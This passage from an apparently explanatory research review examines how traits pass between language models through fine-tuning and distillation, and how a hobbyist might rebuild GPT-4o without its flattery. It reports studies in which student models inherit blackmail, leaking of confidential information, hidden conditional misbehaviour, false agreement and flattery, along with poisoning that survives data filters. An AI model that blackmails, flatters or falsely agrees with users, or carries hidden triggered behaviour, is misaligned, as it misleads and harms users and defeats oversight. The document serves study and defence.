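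Not every student trained on Gemma's replies picked up blackmail. When Conmy trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base on them, it blackmailed in at most 1% of trials. It still engaged with the test, and in one trial it dismissed the emails about the affair as personal. Llama 3.2 3B didn't pick up the trait either, but it was probably too small to follow the scenario. Nobody has established why Nemotron was more susceptible.

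In the censorship experiment, the trait transferred even though there was almost nothing to filter out. The teacher, Qwen3.5-9B, denied about 44% of the documented facts in a set of 90 questions on subjects such as the Tiananmen protests and the Uyghurs. The student, the base version of Llama 3.2 3B, denied about 1% before training. Conmy used a classifier to remove every training example that touched on subjects sensitive in China, and it found only 4 in 20,000. After training on the rest, Llama denied about 35%.

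An untrained base model often fails to answer a question at all, which may partly explain the 1%. But the denial rate depended heavily on the teacher. Conmy wrote 660 prompts about China and added them to the 20,000, so they made up only about 3% of the data. When Qwen answered them, Llama's denial rate rose to 48%. When Gemma 3 27B answered them honestly, the rate fell to about 5%.

These results differ from those of the earlier experiment, in which a Qwen model kept its views on China after training on Claude's everyday answers. The Qwen model had already learned those views, and it trained on only 1,000 answers. A base model without settled views is probably easier to influence.

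Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, found a similar difference in records of AI agents using software tools. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 1,000 such records that included harmful actions, such as slowing down another program to free up computing power. Training Llama 3.3 70B on these records raised the rate at which it leaked confidential information from 4.6% to 24.9% in a test. Deleting every harmful action from the records before training left the rate at 24.6%. Training instead on harmless records that Gemini wrote from scratch for the same tasks resulted in a rate of 15.5%.

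Unlike deleting, rewriting therefore helped, but harmless records still accounted for about half of the original increase. A public dataset of tool use raised the rate only to 7.3%. These rates all come from repeated runs of a single test prompt, so they may not hold in other situations.

### When filtering works

Deleting data sometimes works. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tested it on seven habits that OLMo 3 7B shows after SFT, including refusing harmful requests, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. They trained the model with LoRA on about 25,000 examples and ranked the examples by how much each seemed to contribute to a habit. Their ranking methods ranged from asking another model to read each example to estimating each example's influence on the weights. They then deleted the top 10% or 25%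 of examples and trained again.

For most habits, deleting the examples that seemed most responsible worked no better than deleting the same number at random. The result for validating feelings is the most relevant to GPT-4o. Only about 0.2% of the examples paired "valid" with a word such as "feelings" or "concern", yet deleting the 10% that seemed most responsible didn't make the model use such phrases less.

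Refusal was the exception, since deleting the examples most associated with it reduced refusals. A model trained only on programming problems didn't learn to refuse, though it did present both sides of issues and lean liberal. Adding refusal-associated examples to its training data brought refusals back.

Filtering also worked when the trait came from one distinct source. In a check of their methods, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Training on the mixture made the model give broadly harmful answers 18.7% of the time. When another model chose 6,000 examples to delete, 5,837 of them were risky financial advice, and the rate fell to zero. Deleting half the data at random reduced the rate only to 13.9%.

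Rosser and Lee suggest that OLMo had already learned many of its chatbot habits before SFT, in a training stage that included instructions and worked reasoning. Almost any chat data then brings them out together. This cannot fully explain the habit of validating feelings, which their tests suggest OLMo learned during SFT. When they started from an earlier version of OLMo that had not gone through that stage, filtering reduced the habit somewhat more.

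### Four explanations

**Filters can miss mild examples.** A filter can remove a reply full of despair but keep a hundred slightly gloomy ones, and those may be enough to transfer the trait. Conmy tested this with Gemma 3 27B, a model prone to distress when users tell it that it is wrong. Conmy removed every reply that scored at least 1 out of 10 for negative emotion and trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base on the rest. Qwen still became gloomier than it did after training on Llama's replies. One of its answers included the line "My mind is going around the drain".

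A stricter filter deleted every reply that any of several passes had flagged, removing 1,988 replies instead of 1,011. The average score fell only from 0.68 to 0.63, which is within the variation between training runs. Conmy concludes that harsher filtering of the same kind won't solve the problem. The test doesn't rule out that the student learned gloom from examples too mild for any judge to flag. Most of the student's gloom was also mild, with scores of 1 or 2.

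A trait can transfer even when the teacher writes none of the training text. In an experiment reported in *Imprinting* (2026), the student wrote the text and the teacher only scored it. Students trained on a harm-accepting teacher's scores became less inclined to avoid harm than students trained on a harm-avoiding teacher's scores. Mild examples in a teacher's replies can't explain that result. However, a builder with only transcripts has no scores to train on.

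**A persona inferred from the whole dataset.** On Marks and colleagues' theory, every reply in the training data is evidence about which character the student is playing. The student might compare two candidates, one with the trait and one without. The evidence then adds up as

log odds = log prior odds + Σ log [p(reply | character with the trait) / p(reply | character without it)]

In an invented example, the two characters start with equal odds, so the first term is 0. Of 10,000 replies, 700 mention dates and favour the confused character by 0.1 each, totalling 70. The other 9,300 favour it by 0.001 each, totalling 9.3. Deleting the date replies removes most of the evidence, but the remaining 9.3 still favours the confused character by about 11,000 to 1. Replacing the date replies with 700 that favour the other character by 0.1 each brings the total to 9.3 − 70 = −60.7, and the trait disappears.

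The calculation reproduces the difference between deleting and replacing examples, but it is too simple. It predicts a sudden switch as the balance of evidence changes, but when Google DeepMind mixed Gemini's and OLMo's replies at random, date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share. The three traits also responded to different changes, which is hard to explain if the student learns a single quality of "being like Gemini".

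In another version of the idea, the student infers from the replies that it is Gemma, then imitates what it has read about Gemma's behavior. Conmy tested this by removing every reply that contained a word such as "Google", "Gemma" or "DeepMind". A student trained on the remaining replies no longer identified as Gemma but was just as gloomy, so its gloom didn't depend on that identity. The test doesn't rule out that the student inferred a gloomy character without naming it.

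Deleting all the replies about dates leaves the student with no examples of how to handle dates, so it may fall back on what it learned in pre-training. This could explain Gemini's negative emotion, which depended more on the prompts and the base model than on the teacher. It can't explain date confusion or blackmail, because students with the same base model and prompts behaved differently after training on different teachers' replies. It also doesn't explain the Llama student, whose base model denied almost none of the facts about China.

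The gap left by the deleted examples may still matter, because a student could fill it by generalising from the teacher's replies to nearby prompts instead of from pre-training. In that case too, deletion would fail and replacement would work, so the main result can't show whether the student is generalising in the ordinary way or inferring a persona. Google DeepMind doesn't settle which explanation is right.

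Conmy's results on gloom also complicate the account of negative emotion. On OLMo-style prompts, Qwen became gloomier with Gemma as its teacher than with Llama, whereas the choice of teacher made little difference for Gemini. Gemini's base model may already have tended towards negative emotion strongly enough to hide a small effect of the teacher, or Gemma 3 may have been a stronger source of it than the teachers in the Gemini study.

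**Subliminal learning** is the least likely of the four explanations for these results, because the effect is usually weak or absent between unrelated models. Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had different starting weights, and Conmy's pairs came from different companies.

When the teacher and student models are related, subliminal learning is another reason to distrust filters. *The Balloon Effect* (2026) describes an experiment in which both were Qwen3-4B. The researchers forced nearly every number in the teacher's lists to follow a fixed schedule, so the teacher could choose little more than commas, spacing and when to stop. Teachers with opposite preferences then wrote identical answers at least 92% of the time, yet their students still differed. For one pair of animals, the difference was reversed, so blocking the main way a preference is passed on can also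 change what the student learns.

### Phantom transfer and the words a filter misses

Preferences can also survive filtering by means other than subliminal learning. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) showed that a preference can pass between model families through ordinary written answers. They prompted a teacher to feel positively about a subject, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, while it gave brief answers to general requests. They then deleted every answer that matched any of about 100 word patterns related to the subject, and every answer in which another model detected the sentiment. Students trained on the remaining answers still acquired the preference in nearly all combinations of teacher, student and subject, while students of an unprompted teacher almost never named the subject as a favourite.

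Because the researchers were studying deliberate tampering with training data, they also tested 11 defences that act on the data. None reliably stopped the effect, even when the defender knew the subject and the method. The strongest defence was having another model rewrite every answer. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions from this marginal, but some of GPT-4.1 mini's were large. Its rate of naming Reagan as a favourite fell from 78% to 24%, and its rates for Catholicism and Stalin also more than halved. However, its rate for the United Kingdom rose from 36% to 52%.

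Critics doubt that anything mysterious remained in the filtered text. Conmy questions whether the results are sound and cites work by Blank and Bhatia suggesting that the filters missed indirect associations, such as London with rain or "fish and" with "chips". A filter for British institutions would leave such phrases in, and a student model pre-trained on similar text could connect them with Britain.

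Later evidence supports the critics on how the transfer works. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, converted each answer to a list of numbers representing its meaning, subtracted the numbers for unbiased answers to the same prompt, and averaged the differences over the dataset. They then looked for the words closest to that average. For one pro-British dataset written by GPT-4.1, these included "telly", "bloke" and "Mum". The words didn't have to appear in the answers, but the average meaning of the answers was shifted slightly towards them.

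When Jürß and Liò used unbiased answers from the same teacher for comparison, their best method found a related word among the 20 closest for 97% of the true biases and gave false alarms for 7% of the others. When they used other models' answers instead, it found a related word for only 57% and gave false alarms for 11%. The method often identified only a general area, such as religion instead of Catholicism, and it couldn't tell whether a dataset was for or against its subject.

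"Phantom" is a misleading name for the signal if it is in the meaning of the text, but filters still miss it because no single answer contains enough of it to catch. Draganov and colleagues propose that models learn common associations in pre-training, which would let subtle wording influence models from different families. They also found that answers to open-ended prompts carried the preference better than answers to prompts with few reasonable replies. Companionship logs are mostly open-ended conversation.

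### Looking for the trait in the weights

The changes that training makes to the student might reveal a trait even when reading the data doesn't. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called STIFLE that looks for an unknown trait in those changes. It relies on the idea that a teacher's trait affects everything the teacher writes in much the same way, whereas the skills a student learns vary from task to task.

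The teacher first produces several datasets on different tasks, and each one trains a separate copy of the same starting model. Let Δⱼ be the change in the weights from dataset j, Δ̄ the average change, and S the matrix that measures how the changes vary around that average. The estimated direction of the trait is

û ∝ S⁻¹ Δ̄

Multiplying by S⁻¹ shrinks the estimate along directions where the weight changes differ between datasets. Suppose four datasets move the weights along a trait direction by 0.9, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.1, and along a skill direction by 1, 1, 7 and 7. The averages are 1 and 4, so the average change points mostly towards the skill. The variances are 0.01 and 9, and the two sets of values are uncorrelated. Dividing each average by its variance gives 100 for the trait and about 0.44 for the skill, so the estimate now points almost entirely towards the trait.

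Egan and colleagues can then subtract that direction from a trained student or exaggerate it. They tested this on ten kinds of data, including lists of numbers, lists of names and summaries of news stories, all generated by teachers they had prompted to love a particular animal. They estimated the direction from nine datasets and applied it to a student trained on the tenth. Subtracting the right amount removed the preference with little loss of performance on the task. Exaggerating the direction made the student mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, which would reveal the trait to someone who didn't know what to look for.

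These tests cover only animal preferences in one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with rank-8 LoRA and a teacher that shared the student's starting weights. The method also returns a direction even when no trait is there, so a person has to interpret the result. Egan and colleagues didn't try the harder test of a hereditary trait that crosses model families, such as Nemotron's blackmail.

STIFLE isn't well suited to a GPT-4o log. A builder could split the log by subject and train a student on each part, but GPT-4o's warmth, rhythm and favourite phrases are probably as consistent across the parts as its flattery is. The estimated direction could then contain much of the persona the builder wants to keep.

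### Cleaning a personal chat log

None of these experiments used a personal chat log or tried to filter out GPT-4o's flattery. In the closest one, Rosser and Lee tried and failed to stop OLMo from validating feelings. Deletion is also poorly suited to sycophantic agreement, since a search of OLMo's preference data found almost no examples of giving way to the user to delete. Removing messages that contain "genius" or "brilliant" probably won't produce a copy that doesn't flatter.

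Deletion could even make the copy worse. Refusal was the only habit that Rosser and Lee could reliably filter out. Someone who deletes GPT-4o's refusals because they were annoying, and deletes its flattery too, may get a copy that is less cautious but still flatters users. If the student starts as an instruct model, its existing refusal habits would limit the damage.

A more promising approach is to keep the user's message and train on a different reply. If replacing 5 to 10% of the data is enough, as it was for Gemini's traits, that means 800 to 1,600 conversations in a log the size of Luca's. Choosing them is hard. The prompts that controlled blackmail were about roleplay, which wasn't obvious in advance from the trait itself. For flattery, a sensible first guess is every message in which the user shares a plan, a piece of writing or an opinion, including those that GPT-4o answered without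 flattery.

Another model can write the new answers, but the student may then learn that model's voice and possibly its name. The user could instead edit the replies by hand, keeping GPT-4o's phrasing and changing only its judgement, but nobody has tested whether such light editing is enough. Paraphrasing weakened phantom transfer only in some cases, so changing the wording alone is unreliable.

Builders can test what works on their own logs by training four copies: one on the full log, one with the suspect conversations deleted, one with the same number deleted at random, and one with the suspect replies replaced. Comparing the two deletions shows whether the filter does anything beyond shrinking the dataset. Conmy spent about $3 generating Gemma's 20,000 replies and $30 training the 9-billion-parameter Qwen on them, so the test is affordable with a small student. The result may not carry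 over to a larger student, because Gemma's blackmail passed to Nemotron but not to Qwen.

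## Can a copy keep the warmth and lose the flattery?

Replacing suspect replies may reduce a copy's flattery, but it could also remove the warmth that people miss in GPT-4o. Training a model to sound warmer can make it accept more false claims, though researchers dispute how much of this effect comes from the warmth itself. A good prompt can already separate warmth from flattery fairly well in current models. Several training methods might do the same for a copy, but there are no known attempts to use them on a companion's transcripts.

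### Does warmth make a model less accurate?

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) ran an experiment similar to rebuilding GPT-4o. They took 1,617 ChatGPT conversations from ShareGPT and told GPT-4o to rewrite the replies in a warmer style without changing the content. They then used SFT to train five models on the rewritten conversations: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen2.5 32B and GPT-4o itself.

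The original models gave wrong answers 4% to 35% of the time on tests of trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. Training them to be warmer raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. The increase was 11.9 points when the user sounded sad and about 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer.

Several controls suggest that the warm style caused most of the increase in errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on general knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. Their replies were shorter, but after adjusting for length, the average increase in errors was still 7.0 points. The researchers also trained Qwen, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, and were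 consistently lower than the warm models'.

However, the warm replies were more than friendly. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), includes the rewriting prompt, which contained instructions to reassure and encourage users and validate their feelings. A model trained on thousands of such replies may learn to validate people in every answer. So the experiment shows that this kind of warmth can reduce accuracy, but a milder kind might not.

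*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) added a control that the first study lacked by also training models on the original replies, with no change of tone. The researchers rebuilt the dataset at about ten times its original size and trained three models of roughly 8 billion parameters each. The table shows how many questions each model answered correctly.

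| Model and test | Before training | Trained on original replies | Trained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, misconceptions | 74% | 65% | 65% |
| Qwen3, misconceptions | 82% | 73% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1, misconceptions | 73% | 70% | 71% |
| Llama 3.1, trivia | 66% | 64% | 60% |
| Qwen3, trivia | 54% | 49% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-R1, trivia | 49% | 35% | 44% |

The original replies reduced accuracy on questions about misconceptions at least as much as the warm replies did. The warm replies reduced accuracy on trivia slightly more than the originals for Llama and Qwen, but much less for DeepSeek. Shi and colleagues conclude that these losses came mainly from the mismatch between chat transcripts and factual tests.

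The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Small models trained on a lot of chat may lose accuracy whatever the tone of the chat. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold control only on larger models and with a tenth of the data, so fine-tuning alone did little harm and the effect of tone was easier to see. Luca's author trained a large model on a large log, so either problem could affect that copy.

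Shi and colleagues' results also provide little evidence about false agreement, because Llama sided with the user 96.3% of the time on their sycophancy test before any training, and warm training could hardly raise that rate.

Their second experiment suggests that uniform warmth does have a drawback. GPT-4o answered the same 4,803 prompts in two ways: warmly throughout, or in a tone suited to the task, such as direct for mathematics, firm for prompts that invited sycophancy and warm for emotional support. On a test of whether models stay honest under pressure, students trained on the varied tones scored 42% (Llama), 51% (Qwen) and 62% (DeepSeek), compared with 27%, 22% and 55% for those trained on uniform warmth. The firm answers probably differed in content as well as tone, so the benefit may come from examples of honest disagreement. Even the students trained on varied tones sided with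 the user more than 90% of the time on the sycophancy test.

### Warmth without agreement

Emotional support and independent judgement can rise together. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) gave nine models a description of an invented user, including age, employment and personality. A judge model compared their replies with replies written without the description. On requests for personal advice, the personalised reply was more emotionally validating in 65.8% of pairs, where no effect would give 50%. But it accepted the user's view of the problem more readily in only 26.8% of pairs.

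In debates, by contrast, the personalised reply was more open to the user's position in 72.6% of pairs when the user disagreed with the model. In ten-round debates with one Qwen model, the description alone didn't significantly change how often the model abandoned its position, but arguments based on the user's personal experience made it do so more often. Kelley and Riedl suggest that models act as peers in debates and as advisers in the earlier setting. A companion is closer to a peer, so a copy with a detailed memory of its user might abandon its position most easily when the user argues from personal experience.

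*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can be kind and firm in the same conversation. A simulated user sends five messages, and a judge model scores the transcript separately for sycophancy, such as giving in to pressure or praising someone beyond what the evidence supports, and for coldness, such as ignoring or distorting what the user said about their feelings. Eight current models were sycophantic in 26.2% to 64.4% of the 390 scenarios designed to provoke sycophancy. Seven of them were cold in at most 5.5% of another 110 scenarios.

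A system prompt that put accuracy first reduced Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy from 64.4% to 7.4%, but raised the model's rate of coldness from 5.5% to 41.8%. Pulipaka and colleagues then wrote a prompt that asked for the same firmness along with proportionate warmth. Without any retraining, this prompt reduced Gemini's sycophancy from 64.4% to 24.9% and GPT-6 Astra's from 27.4% to 8.2%. None of the four models tested with it was cold in more than 2 of the 110 scenarios. The researchers tuned the prompt to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

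### Finding a trait inside the model

A builder who wants the change in the weights could use persona vectors, a method developed by Runjin Chen and colleagues in 2025. As *Toward Steering LLM Personality* explains, the method starts from a short description of a trait, such as sycophancy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet turns this into pairs of opposite system prompts and 40 neutral questions. The model under study answers each question ten times under each prompt, while the researchers record its internal activity at one layer as a list of numbers, h. The persona vector is

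v = average of h over replies with the trait − average of h over replies with its opposite

Features that both sets share, such as language or sentence structure, cancel out.

The builder can use this vector to examine a log before training on it. The student processes GPT-4o's replies and then its own replies to the same messages, and the builder subtracts the student's average h from the average for GPT-4o's replies. Suppose h has only two numbers and v is (2, 0). If GPT-4o's replies average (2.5, 4) and the student's average (1, 1), the difference is (1.5, 3). The 1.5 is the difference along the trait vector, and the 3 reflects something else, perhaps rhythm. In tests on eight datasets, the more closely this difference matched the vector, the more the trait grew during fine-tuning. Averaging over a whole log might reveal a shift too faint for a filter to find in any single reply.

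Subtracting the vector while a finished model is running weakens the trait, but in these tests it also lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Chen's group avoided that drop by *adding* the vector during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards. SFT raises the score of the next token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. If a student gives "wonderful" a probability of 0.1, the increase is proportional to 0.9. If the added vector raises that probability to 0.7, the increase is proportional to only 0.3, so training shifts the weights less towards flattery. Once the vector is removed, the student flatters less than it would have after ordinary training.

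The same step could remove warmth if the two traits overlap inside the model. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured a related overlap between warmth and compliance with harmful requests. For example, if the cosine between the warmth and compliance directions were 0.6, moving a model 10 units towards warmth would also move it 6 units towards compliance. With a cosine of 0.1, it would move only 1 unit towards compliance. The overlap was high in Llama 3.1 8B and low in Mistral and Qwen, so the choice of student model may affect how much warmth survives.

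A builder should also make separate vectors for praise and false agreement, since Vennemeyer and colleagues found that models represent the two almost independently. A single vector for "sycophancy" might mostly capture praise and leave the false agreement in place.

### Giving the student an excuse

Inoculation prompting reduces the pressure on a model to learn an unwanted trait during training. The builder changes only the text of the training examples, adding an instruction that asks for the trait and keeping the replies the same, then leaves the instruction out when using the finished model. Because the instruction already makes the trait likely, fitting the replies requires less change to how the model behaves without the instruction.

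In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan, Woodruff and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics problems, half in Spanish and half in French. Afterwards it answered unrelated requests in Spanish about 60% of the time. They then repeated the training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before only the Spanish examples. When tested without that instruction, the new model never answered in Spanish.

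In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) applied the method to sycophancy. They trained Gemma 2B on replies that praised users' solutions to math problems and confirmed that they were right. The solutions in the training data were all correct, but the model learned to confirm wrong ones too. Most instructions stating that the user was correct reduced this false agreement. Instructions to praise the user reduced the praise, but most of them left false agreement unchanged or increased it. To reduce both praise and false agreement, a builder would therefore need a separate instruction for each.

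The wording also matters in ways that are hard to predict. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective.

More seriously, the trait can come back. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) used inoculation on models trained on insecure code, obvious lies and other bad behaviour. The models passed ordinary tests but misbehaved when a system prompt resembled the training instruction, even if the prompt was harmless or meant the opposite. If flattery works the same way, a copy inoculated with "You always flatter the user" might flatter more when its owner writes "You never flatter the user".

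Diluting bad examples with good ones had a similar weakness. GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in standard tests, but 22.3% of the time when the prompt asked for answers in a code format. A companion trained on a mixed log could likewise flatter its user less when helping with spreadsheets but still do so in intimate conversations.

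### Adding and subtracting trained traits

In July 2026 researchers published a way to adjust a model's traits after training by doing arithmetic on LoRA weights. They trained separate corrections that raised or lowered five traits from human psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. With original weights W₀ and two corrections Δ₁ and Δ₂, the adjusted model is

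W = W₀ + aΔ₁ + bΔ₂

Setting a to 0.5 halves the first correction, and setting it to −1 reverses it. Each correction is the product of two thin grids. To reverse a correction, a builder must change the sign of only one grid, because changing both leaves the product the same.

Adding and reversing corrections worked fairly well. With one correction to raise extraversion and another to lower conscientiousness, Llama 3.1 8B scored about the same on each trait as it had with only the correction for that trait. Reversing the correction for higher neuroticism made Gemma 3 27B show less frustration with impossible problems. With five corrections combined, Llama's general knowledge mostly held up until their total strength reached about twice that of a single correction.

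For a copy of GPT-4o, the builder could train one correction on the log and another on examples of false agreement, then subtract some of the second from the first:

W = W₀ + Δ_log − cΔ_agreement

The builder could then raise c until the copy stopped giving in, without retraining it each time. But the researchers haven't established whether their corrections still work on a model already fine-tuned into a very different persona.

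Subtracting agreeableness as a whole would be a mistake. Lowering it made Llama more willing to comply with harmful requests, perhaps because the researchers' definition of agreeableness included concern for others. The training method also had side effects. A control correction meant to leave all five traits alone changed how often Llama apologised when wrongly criticised, and the change was almost as large as the one from the correction for higher agreeableness. A builder therefore needs a control correction trained the same way on neutral examples.

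### What a hobbyist could use

The balanced prompt is the easiest option to try first, although a copy may follow prompts less reliably than the models in *FIGS*. If that isn't enough, the builder can replace GPT-4o's answers to selected messages or use inoculation prompting, which keeps GPT-4o's wording and requires only a small change to the script that prepares the training examples.

The builder still has to decide which examples get the instruction. In the Spanish and French experiment, the model learned whatever the unmarked examples showed, so leaving mildly flattering replies unmarked could still teach flattery. Marking every reply avoids that, but a broad instruction could suppress warmth too. In another of Tan and colleagues' experiments, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. Inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish also made it learn the capitals less well, but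 this didn't happen with Qwen. A narrow instruction such as "Treat the user's claims as correct" is probably safer than "Be a supportive friend".

Persona vectors and LoRA arithmetic require more programming and a student with downloadable weights, such as Gemma 4 31B. For most hobbyists, a persona vector is more useful for checking a log than for changing the training. The subtraction in LoRA arithmetic needs a second dataset, which the builder can generate by prompting the student to agree with false statements in a neutral tone. If the examples are warm, the subtraction could also remove warmth.

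### Testing whether the warmth survived

A useful test would compare the untrained student, an ordinary copy, the modified copy and one of the GPT-4o versions still in the API. Each would receive pairs of messages that express the same feeling but differ in one fact. For example, a user who is anxious about money might make a true statement about how their savings are protected in one message and a false statement in the other. The modified copy should accept the true statement, reject the false one and respond to the anxiety in both messages. The test needs the true statements because a copy that contradicted every user would pass a test with only false ones.

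If the ordinary copy accepts 40% of false claims and the modified one 25%, the builder needs to test each model on about 150 false claims for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Some should come in longer conversations, because 94% of the sycophancy failures cited in *FIGS* came after the first reply. The test should also include challenges to correct answers, with and without a named alternative, and should measure excessive praise separately.

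Warmth is harder to score automatically. Ibrahim and colleagues mainly measured it with SocioT Warmth, which compares how likely a text is to follow words such as "My friend said" and "The stranger said". They also confirmed with human ratings that their models seemed warmer. Shi and colleagues had people rate the empathy of individual replies from 1 to 5, then tested how often automatic measures picked the higher-rated reply in a pair. SocioT Warmth picked it only 31% of the time, worse than guessing, while Gemini 2.5 Flash picked it about 80% of the time.

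A companion's user is probably the best judge of its warmth, comparing unlabelled replies from the ordinary and modified copies. The user's messages should contain no false claims, so that the user isn't simply choosing the copy that agrees. *FIGS* has a helpful check, which is to delete the warm words from each reply and see whether the rest still addresses the person who wrote the message. A reply that opens with "I'm so sorry" and continues with generic advice would fail.

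### When uncritical support is what the user valued

Some users may not want a copy that passes this test. For someone who valued GPT-4o because it took their side, a companion that weighs the evidence before offering support has lost part of its character. They may already have plenty of people who criticise them.

Research on how people perceive chatbots gives this view some support. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) divides sycophancy into three parts and finds that people respond well to one, excitement, but not to another, obsequiousness. It also links sycophancy to empathy, so a less sycophantic copy might seem less understanding.

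Reducing the heaviest flattery may make replies only slightly less warm on most subjects. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people rated replies that ranged from critical to extremely sycophantic. Critical replies felt the least warm, but replies didn't keep feeling warmer as they became more validating. The exception was conflicts in personal relationships, where the most sycophantic replies felt warmer again.

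Uncritical support in those conversations can also harm other people. Kelley and Riedl cite research in which sycophantic replies made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict. Lavish praise for a first poem mostly risks harming the user who wants it, but one-sided advice about a quarrel can also harm the user's partner or friend. A builder could keep GPT-4o's enthusiasm for poems and reduce only its agreement with false claims and unfair judgements of other people.

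## Does retiring a model contain its behaviour?

Retiring GPT-4o ended most people's contact with it, but its behaviour could still survive in several ways. OpenAI said it retired the model because few people still chose it, and according to its *Model release notes*, it removed GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini from ChatGPT on the same day. Containment therefore doesn't seem to have been the aim. But anyone who blames GPT-4o for flattery or emotional dependence has reason to ask whether those effects ended when it was retired.

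### Where the behaviour can survive

The model itself is the most exact source for copying its behaviour. OpenAI still runs two versions from 2024 through the API, and it could still keep the weights after that service ends in January 2027.

Users' chat logs are another source for copying a retired model. OpenAI can delete its own record of a conversation, but not a copy exported to someone's laptop. The day after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, *Open Source GPT-4o Petition* (Damore, 2026) pointed users to free guides for rebuilding the chatbot at home. One guide covered 7-billion-parameter models, and another, for 67-billion-parameter models, was still in progress.

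GPT-4o's behaviour can also reach later models in two ways even if nobody wants GPT-4o back. Transcripts that people post online can end up in later models' pre-training data, and developers can use an old model to write or grade the training data for a new one.

### Absorbing behaviour from published text

*Story Imprinting* (2026) tests whether a chatbot can pick up behaviour from text about other characters. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one human character helps another. In some, the person being helped turns rude, and the helper responds with subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone. The researchers then had another model play a user in 12 new situations, who either stayed polite or insulted the chatbot midway.

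When 100 of the 6,000 stories were of this kind, the chatbot gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one. When all the stories were harmless, it did so in 0.9% of conversations with a rude user. The chatbot had learned a human character's conditional habit and applied it in its own conversations.

A second experiment used Kimi K2.6, an open model. The stories' narration described body language suggesting that the helper disliked spreadsheets, although the helper never complained and gave good advice about them. After training, the model chose spreadsheet tasks less often. A reader of GPT-4o's transcripts might likewise infer an attitude GPT-4o never stated, and so might a student model.

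The researchers also found that chatbots learn more from characters who resemble them. In one dataset, helpful characters started talking about bees when someone told them not to do something, while dismissive characters talked about crows. The trained chatbot mostly learned to talk about bees. When a system prompt made the chatbot dismissive, it learned more from the dismissive characters.

On this evidence, conversations with a helpful chatbot should influence a new chatbot more than most fiction does. But the study used stories about humans, not chat logs. It also trained on the stories last, so no later training could overwrite their effect, and the harmful behaviour appeared in at least 1.7% of them. By comparison, even 10 billion tokens of GPT-4o's conversations would make up less than 0.1% of a 15-trillion-token pre-training dataset, and the developer would then train the model further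 to behave as intended. The study therefore makes this route plausible but doesn't show that it matters much in practice.

### Old models as teachers

A developer could carry a retired model's habits into its successor more directly, by training the successor on the old model's replies. Google DeepMind's experiments with Gemini showed that one model's replies can pass date confusion and blackmail to another. OpenAI hasn't published the training data for GPT-4o's successors, so outsiders can't check whether they inherited its habits this way.

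A company might still want an old model's abilities. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) tested ways to pass on a skill without an unwanted trait. They prompted a Qwen model to love a particular animal, then trained Llama 3.3 70B on its answers to chat requests and olympiad mathematics problems. They removed answers that mentioned the animal, but Llama still picked up the preference. The table shows how several changes to the training data affected the preference and Llama's accuracy in mathematics.

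| Training data | Preference for the animal | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 answers, used once each | 34% | 77% |
| 1,000 answers, used 16 times each | 2% | About the same |
| Questions paraphrased, answers unchanged | 22% | 78% |
| Answers paraphrased in sections | 11% | 73% |
| Answers paraphrased whole | 5% | 53% |

Training repeatedly on a smaller set of examples worked best. The researchers suspect but haven't confirmed that the student memorised specific wording instead of learning the faint pattern behind it. This method would be a poor way to remove GPT-4o's flattery, because a student that memorised GPT-4o's wording would also memorise its compliments.

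### Why retirement may contain most of it

Few people will take these routes on purpose. By OpenAI's figures, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day in January 2026, when paying subscribers could pick it from a menu in ChatGPT. Fine-tuning a copy is harder, since it requires an export, some programming and a powerful graphics card, and the result only approximates the original. Many people who liked GPT-4o will have moved to another chatbot.

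Retiring a default chatbot can also greatly reduce the total number of flattering replies, even if its copies flatter more often, because far fewer people use the copies. Suppose 100 million people each receive ten replies a day from a chatbot that flatters in 10% of them, for a total of 100 million flattering replies a day. After the company retires it, 10,000 enthusiasts run copies that flatter in 34% of replies, and each enthusiast receives 100 replies a day. The copies produce 340,000 flattering replies a day, about 0.3% of the old total.

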